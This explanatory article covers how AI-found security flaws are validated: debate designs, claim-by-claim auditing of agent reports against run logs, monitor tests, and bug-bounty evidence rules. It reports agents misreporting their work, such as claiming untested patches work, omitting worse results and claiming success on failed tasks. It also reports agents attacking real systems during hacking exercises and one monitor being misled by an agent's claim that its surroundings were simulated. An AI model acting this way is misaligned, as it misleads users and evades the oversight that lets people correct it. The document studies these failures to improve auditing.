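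In one mock court case, the code didn't check for negative positions in a list, so an attacker could read data outside the list. The security researcher reported this flaw and a supposed problem with how the code handled data types. The code author conceded the missing check but disputed the other claim. The board ruled the missing check valid and of high severity, and the other claim only partly valid. *TitanCA* (2026), a system for finding vulnerabilities in open-source software, uses this mock court to make its final decisions.

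The security blog INSERT CHAOS describes a design that tests findings more directly in *The Prover, The Skeptic, and The Judge*. A cheap model, the prover, finds a flaw and supplies evidence. A stronger model, the skeptic, tries to disprove it. For example, if the prover claims that an attacker can read private data, the skeptic opens the same page while logged out to check whether the data was ever private. The judge runs no tests and decides only from what the other two present. Its verdict can be "confirmed", "refuted", "inconclusive" or, for claims that only a person could test safely, "needs manual".

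The author prefers to run each role separately, so that the skeptic sees the claim and its evidence but not the prover's reasoning. Agarwal hid the advocate's reasoning from most critics for the same reason. The author also warns that a skeptic without a detailed checklist may simply agree, but the post includes no measurements. Cloudflare's audit system uses only skeptics, which try to disprove each finding.

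Model judges often accept wrong answers, which is a good reason to assign somebody to argue against a finding. Agarwal cites a study by Jain and colleagues in which model judges accepted 96% of correct answers but rejected fewer than 25% of wrong ones. Acceptance by such a judge would multiply the odds that a finding is real by less than 1.3. Jain and colleagues got better results by letting a minority of judges veto an answer than by combining the verdicts of 14 models.

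### Whether debate is worth its cost

The mock court roughly doubled the score of a single GPT-4o agent on a test made up of pairs of nearly identical functions, one vulnerable and one safe. A model had to classify both functions correctly to get a pair right. The best earlier result was 12.4% of pairs, from GPT-4, while tossing a coin for each function would get 25%. Doubling a score in that range still leaves most pairs wrong. Extra rounds of argument did not help with GPT-4o.

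*Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) had three agents with different styles of reasoning debate whether code was vulnerable. Each agent alone scored 10 to 13 points lower than the group on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of real flaws found. But three agents do more work than one, and a single agent might have improved with several attempts.

The best tests of that possibility come from general reasoning questions. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models. Three agents debating for three rounds beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points on three of four tasks. A majority vote over nine separate answers from the same model took about as much computation as the debate. Debate did not beat the vote on any task and scored 2.3 points lower on one.

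In some tests, debate did worse than a single model. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Qwen model told to work carefully answered 66.7% of hard questions correctly, using about 600 tokens. Copies of the same model debating each other answered 60.7% correctly and used more than 17,000 tokens. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of other models' answers. The best single judge scored 89.6%, and the best debate scored 87.0%.

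*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) did find debate more accurate than voting on a comparable budget, at 70.0% against 68.7%. *PACE* (2026) reviews several other comparisons with matched budgets, and in most of them a single agent or a vote did at least as well as debate. One of these studies, by Kim and colleagues, found that extra agents help less as the underlying model improves, and eventually do harm.

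Shared errors probably explain much of this, since copies of one model are less able to correct each other's mistakes. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, teams of different models overturned 64% of their wrong initial majorities, compared with 43% for teams of identical models. Voting removes random mistakes but not shared ones, so nine votes from one model would not have exposed the shared assumption about OpenSSL.

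Widyasari and colleagues provide the closest comparison of costs in security. Their mock court using GPT-3.5 scored 70% higher than a single GPT-4o agent and cost less. This result favors debate, but both models are old, and a single GPT-3.5 agent with the same budget might also have improved. On present evidence, a team with money for more review would do better to spend it on a reviewer model from another developer, or one that can run tests, than on another round of debate between copies of one model.

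### Models as judges of patches

Once a finding has a patch, a team can also use a model to check whether the patch works. Lbath and colleagues cite a June 2026 benchmark by the security company Mobb, in which a model judge's verdicts on real vulnerability fixes matched a careful human reading in 85% of cases.

How good that agreement figure is depends on how many of the patches were bad. In 1Password's test, only 26% of the model-written patches were fully correct, so a judge that rejected every patch would have been right 74% of the time. With the same mix, a judge that was right about 85% of the good patches and 85% of the bad ones would accept about 22 good patches and 11 bad ones out of 100, so about a third of the patches it approved would be faulty. Mobb's benchmark may contain a different mix, and a single agreement figure doesn't show whether the judge more often accepts bad patches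 or rejects good ones.

Results from real use look better. OpenAI's Defense Factory writes and checks patches for partner organisations, and a reported 0.53% of its fixes were later rolled back. But people usually undo a patch because it has broken something. A patch that leaves the vulnerability open can stay in place unnoticed, so the rollback rate could leave out the more dangerous errors. Lbath and colleagues note that most evidence on patch checking comes from the systems' own developers.

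### The 2025 view and the evidence since

In August 2025, Dolan-Gavitt concluded that language models "cannot (yet) be trusted to validate their own findings". He thought this might change. Models from Google and OpenAI had just reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he credited this to the models checking their own work.

His conclusion no longer holds for agents in general. By November 2026, Lbath and colleagues judged that agents could validate vulnerabilities without human help and as reliably as an expert, even with open-weight models. They cite the figures for Mythos Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as well as a security firm that confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack, a commercial agent available to anyone.

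Those figures describe whole systems, and a second opinion alone could hardly produce them. If 20 in 10,000 candidates are real, a system has to multiply the odds that a candidate is real by about 4,500 to reach a precision of 90%. The reviewer in the worked example multiplied them by 18, and the best one on the OWASP Benchmark by about 12. A system with 90% precision must therefore start with candidates that are much more likely to be real, apply much stronger tests, or both. Mythos Preview runs code to test its candidate findings.

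The narrower claim that a model's opinion is not enough still holds. The ten agents who agreed about OpenSSL in 2026 were wrong, and it took a test to correct them. XBOW (2026) still warns that models are persuasive when wrong and may stop before investigating fully. XBOW sells independent validation, so it has an interest in giving this warning, but Agarwal reached the same conclusion and made a practical test compulsory.

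Running code doesn't settle every question either. Most of the findings in curl's November batch were real defects, but few were vulnerabilities. Deciding which defects matter often still requires judgement, as does deciding who should be able to see an invoice. A team that gives these decisions to a reviewer model can first test the model on past reports with known verdicts, counting the real flaws it rejects separately from the false findings it accepts.

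## Comparing what the agent reports with what it did

A reviewer model can judge whether a finding is plausible, but only the run log can show whether the agent ran the test it describes. The log has to come from the harness, which records each tool call as it happens, because an agent's own summary of its session can contain the same errors as its report.

### Auditing a report claim by claim

An auditor, who can be a person or a program, can check a report against its run log in five steps:

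1. Split the report into claims that could be true or false separately. "I reproduced the flaw and fixed it" contains two.
2. Link each claim to a tool call that could support it, and read the output. The agent's messages don't count as support, because they are claims too.
3. Check that the output supports the exact wording of the claim.
4. Find the last change to the code that the claim is about, and check that the test came after it.
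5. Mark the claim as observed, inferred or untested.

A claim is observed if a tool's output shows it directly. It is inferred if it follows from an output by reasoning that nobody has tested. It is untested if no valid event supports it, though it may still be true.

Suppose an agent finds the flaw in the forbidden-file library, which lets visitors read secret.txt by putting two dots in the file name, and writes a patch. These are the relevant events in its run log:

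| Event | Action | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Read server.py, the file that opens requested pages | The code never checks names for two dots |
| 9 | Started the library and requested "../secret.txt" | The text of secret.txt |
| 12 | Edited server.py to refuse every name containing two dots | File saved |
| 14 | Restarted the library and repeated the request | "403 Forbidden" |
| 17 | Edited server.py again so that names such as "notes..txt" work | File saved |
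| 18 | Sent the report | None |

The report makes six claims, the first three about the original library and the others about the patch and older releases.

| Claim | Supporting event | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| server.py doesn't check names for two dots | Event 4 | Observed |
| A visitor can read secret.txt | Event 9 | Observed |
| A visitor can read every file that the library can open | Event 9 shows one file, and the code suggests the rest | Inferred |
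| The patch stops the attack | Event 14, which came before the edit in event 17 | Untested |
| The library's own tests still pass | None | Untested |
| Every release since version 2.0 has the flaw | None | Untested |

Event 9 also came before the last edit, but it is valid evidence for the second claim, which is about the unpatched library. The claim about the patch is about the final version, which never ran. The edit in event 17 could have reopened the hole, even though it looks minor. If the new code refuses only names that begin with "../", a visitor can still request "images/../../secret.txt".

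In an accurate report, the agent would say that a visitor can read secret.txt and probably other files, and that an earlier version of the patch blocked the test request. It would also say that it had not tested the final patch, run the library's tests or looked at older releases. The auditor could test the final patch and run the library's tests with two commands.

Real agents make the same mistake with outdated tests. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents, then compared their final reports with their run logs. In the tasks of building an agent from scratch, the logs contradicted six reports. In four of those six, the agent said that code worked or had passed a check, although the final version of the code, or of the relevant part, had never run.

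An auditor should also read the log for problems that the report leaves out. In another *AgentSWE* task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tests had scored zero in every round, although its log showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. The agent also left out four results that had got worse in the version it delivered. Checking each claim in the report would catch the wrong scores but not the omission, because the report contained no claim about those four results.

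### Tests that ran but tested the wrong thing

Suppose the agent in the example had repeated its request after the edit in event 17 and received "403 Forbidden" again. The test would come after the last change, and the output would seem to support the claim. But if the agent had forgotten to restart the library, the request would have tested the earlier patch, which was still running in memory. An auditor who checked only the order of events would mark the claim as observed.

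Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found several errors of this kind in real conversations between programmers and coding agents. In one, an agent released a fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy". The health check result was real, but it came from an older version, and the new one had not started.

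In another conversation, an agent rebuilt a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode and tested it with a mock client instead of OpenCode's actual services. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The user tried it right away, and it hung.

A third agent filtered a code checker's output to keep only lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line showed that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." The checker can print that line even when it has found errors, and a later run did find an error. An auditor who saw only the filtered output would have had little reason to doubt the report.

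An auditor can find these errors by asking what the test would have shown if the claim were false. In both cases, the result would have been the same. The library would have refused the request whatever the second edit did, because that edit was not running. The filtered output would have looked the same with or without errors.

A model can reach the right verdict and still give an inaccurate account. In one experiment in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 verdicts that models delivered were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts, which an evaluation that scored only the verdicts would have missed.

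### Warning signs that a program can count

Auditing every claim takes time, so a team with many run logs needs to decide which ones to read first. Simple programs can help by searching for signs of trouble. This invented PoC for the forbidden-file flaw contains two of them:

```python
try:
    reply = request("../secret.txt")
except Exception:
    pass
print("forbidden file read")
```

The third and fourth lines tell the program to ignore any error. The last line prints the success message without checking the reply, so the program would report success even if the library were not running.

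Each sign below has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one:

| Warning sign | What a program can count | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Verified" with no later test | Reports that say "verified" or "tested" when the agent ran nothing after its last edit | The claim concerns the original code |
| Swallowed errors | Places where code catches an error and continues without recording it | The error doesn't affect the result |
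| Unconditional success text | Success messages that no test controls | An earlier failure would have stopped the program |
| Contact outside scope | Network addresses missing from the list of permitted systems | The agent downloaded a tool it needed |

These counts can also miss real problems. The first sign doesn't appear if the agent runs any command after its last edit, even one that only lists files. A program can make its success message depend on a test that always passes, as some of the PoC-Gym programs did.

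Anthropic searched 481 million run logs for more cases like the four hacking exercises that reached real systems. It first scanned the logs for signs of internet contact, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million logs, about 2%, that the scan picked out. This search found all four incidents, including the one that an agent's search in July had missed.

Nearly all of the 9.2 million logs contained nothing as serious as an attack, so an alarm from the first scan was very weak evidence of one. The scan was still useful because it removed 98% of the logs before the more expensive review.

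### How well automated audits catch false claims

Yang and colleagues provide the best measurements of automated audits, although their data come from ordinary programming. They sampled 435 work reports and compared each with the agent's earlier actions. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not fully support it. At least one unfaithful claim appeared in 162 of the reports (37%).

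This standard is more lenient than the five-step audit, because a claim could be untested without counting as unfaithful. The researchers also left a claim unresolved if they could not settle it from the records. The share of reports with at least one untested claim is therefore probably higher than 37%.

They then built a detector, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The detector receives the full report and the run log up to that point, picks out the claims it can check, and compares each with the log. Its instructions draw on errors that Yang and colleagues had found in a separate set of conversations, in which the agent admitted a problem after a user challenged its claim. In most of those errors, the agent had overstated what the work had achieved.

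For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Method | Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | Precision of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 289 (60%) | 78 (4.2%) | 79% |
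| FaithDetector | 421 (87%) | 42 (2.2%) | 91% |

FaithDetector missed 63 unfaithful claims, compared with 195 for the simple question, and raised fewer false alarms. For example, one agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", meaning that more entries load as the user scrolls down, but the code loaded them when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected the difference, but asking the simple question did not reveal it.

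Some of FaithDetector's false alarms came from being too strict. One agent reported that an installation command had created a particular file. The log showed that the file had not existed before and that the command had succeeded. The researchers accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards.

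The detector's precision, like that of reviewer models, depends on the base rate. About one claim in five was unfaithful in this test. If only one in 50 were, the same error rates would give a precision of about 44%. Yang and colleagues recommend using the detector to support human review, and warn that their labels may share some of its errors.

*RUIBench* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on controlling robots, and the agents had to decide when they had finished each task. Claude Code claimed success in 82% of the attempts it failed, and Codex in 71%. A fresh model then judged the final images that the agents had already received, and identified 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's.

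The agent therefore often had evidence available that it had failed, but it made most of its false claims without looking at the scene again. Automatically retrying failed actions reduced the share of failures that the agent reported as successes from 87.5% to 75%, but the robots completed no more tasks. As in the plugin case, checking individual steps did not establish that the whole task had worked.

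An early audit could save the user some work. Yang and colleagues traced 286 cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded the problem. Resolving a case took an average of 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity and about four more messages from the user. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raised the average. The figures exclude false claims that nobody noticed.

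Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained to satisfy such a detector could learn to evade it. An agent could also avoid false claims by making vague ones. The researchers suggest testing for this with three reports of the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one so cautious that it leaves out real progress. A good scoring system should give the accurate report the highest mark.

### When a monitor believes the agent's explanation

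A monitor is a program or model that reads run logs for problems. It can check an agent's actions as well as its claims. It may also have access to the agent's written reasoning, which can help or mislead the monitor. Anthropic tested several monitors on three of the hacking incidents it assessed in September 2026.

Anthropic had recently built live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, to detect attempts to leave a sandbox. It found that they reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents. The existing action classifier in Claude Code was less consistent. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

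The models also responded differently to being blocked. In a small number of reruns, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action, which the classifier also blocked. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information. Claude Code asks the user for approval after three denials in a row, so Anthropic thinks an attack like this could hardly have continued without the user knowing.

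Anthropic also tested an offline monitor, which reads logs after the event. It consists of Claude Opus 4.8 with instructions to look for sabotage and unusually reckless actions, followed by a filter. This monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this explanation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the user's messages, the tool calls and their outputs, the monitor flagged about 50%.

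Removing the reasoning from what the monitor sees does not always help, however. The monitor caught the research model's attack only because the model had identified the harm in its reasoning. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing, perhaps because the actions and outputs alone did not make the harm clear. A team could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate whenever either run raises an alarm, though this would probably produce more false alarms.

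The two cases suggest treating an agent's admissions and reassurances differently. An admission gives a monitor a reason to investigate, even if the rest of the log looks harmless, but a reassurance should not end an investigation unless separate evidence supports it. The results from *AgentSWE* are consistent with this. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion.

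Both monitors and people reading security reports therefore need some evidence that does not depend on the agent's explanation, such as a network record, the state of the affected system or the owner's written permission.

### What GitHub, Google and Apple require

Maintainers who receive a report from outside usually can't audit the run log, because the reporter has it. They can instead ask for evidence they can check themselves, and several large companies tightened their rules on this in 2026.

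GitHub announced in May that a complete report needs a working PoC that shows what an attacker could achieve. A report that says a flaw "could lead to" some harm without demonstrating it is incomplete. In the audit's terms, the harm must be observed rather than inferred. Reporters must also check the list of findings that GitHub does not accept and validate the output of any tool they use. GitHub welcomes AI tools but holds the submitter responsible for the report's accuracy.

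In July, GitHub (2026) began limiting people whose past reports on HackerOne do not meet a quality threshold to four initial submissions. The company also cut its public rewards and created an invitation-only group with higher ones. A critical flaw now earns $10,000 in the public programme and at least $30,000 in the private one. Reporters qualify for the group with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings.

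According to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), many AI-generated reports to Google's bounty programme for open-source software had invented ways of triggering a flaw or described bugs with little effect on security. Google first tried to address this by requiring better proof for certain groups of projects from March. A reporter could meet the requirement by reproducing the flaw in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs with large numbers of unusual inputs, or by getting a patch accepted.

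Despite the earlier requirement, Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products through the programme on 1 October. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the "vast majority" of the growing number of automated submissions were not valid. The requirement covered only some projects, so it did not fully test whether stricter evidence would have been enough. Even with a strict rule, someone has to check whether each report meets it.

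Keverenge (2026) points out in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that the closure came after Google had spent months praising AI for finding bugs. The praise and the closure can be consistent, because Google's own teams can test their agents' findings before passing them on, while the bounty programme has to accept what strangers send.

Apple requires a working exploit or a reliable PoC, with numbered steps for reproducing the flaw. For some kinds of flaw, the exploit must also capture a Target Flag, which works much like a canary. Apple builds these flags into its operating systems, and the captured flag shows what level of access the exploit reached, such as the ability to run code. Because the flag provides objective evidence, Apple pays for these reports before releasing a fix.

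The rules of the three programmes compare as follows:

| | GitHub | Google's open-source bounty | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A working PoC that demonstrates harm | From March, reproduction in OSS-Fuzz or an accepted patch for some projects | A working exploit or reliable PoC, plus a Target Flag for some rewards |
| Limit on reports | Up to four at first for people without a good record | No product vulnerabilities since 1 October | A cap on open reports, with a 30-day wait |
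| Penalty for bad reports | Possible loss of reputation on HackerOne | The closure applies to everybody | A 180-day pause, then possible removal after more than two pauses |
| Options for a blocked reporter | Build a better record | Try another Google programme | Ask Apple to raise the cap |

All three sets of rules disadvantage honest reporters. A newcomer to GitHub's programme is allowed few mistakes and earns less than an established researcher for the same flaw. Someone who finds a flaw in Google's open-source software may have no programme that will pay for it. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

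Apple's cap on open bug-bounty reports has attracted the most criticism because it reportedly delayed a report of a serious flaw. Apple introduced the cap in June and has not disclosed the number. *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026) describes how it affected Bynario, a seven-person security company in Milan. Bynario said that ChatGPT had helped it identify more than 50 potential macOS flaws in three weeks, but that the cap stopped it from reporting at least one serious flaw.

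That flaw, CVE-2026-43760, was in Screen Sharing, which lets someone use a Mac from another computer. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* says that an attacker who had logged in through an older password system could read protected files and then run commands with full control of the machine. It also says the cap blocked five reports, including the one about this flaw. 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* instead says that Bynario had already reported five bugs in 2026 when the cap blocked it.

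The length of the delay is unclear. TechRadar's *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported* has a misleading headline, because Apple did receive a report. According to a timeline in Calif's *No Country for Old Passwords*, Apple received it before 27 July and fixed the flaw on that date. Since the cap began in June, it can't have delayed the fix by more than eight weeks. Apple credited Bynario's founder and two other researchers, so another report may have reached Apple while Bynario was waiting.

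Apple told the Financial Times that researchers can easily ask for a higher limit at any time. But until somebody reads the request, a cap on open reports applies equally to 50 tested findings and 50 guesses. Apple's separate 180-day pause has an exception based on evidence, so a paused researcher can still get a report processed if it captures the relevant Target Flag or comes with a complete virtual copy of iOS or macOS that clearly demonstrates the flaw.
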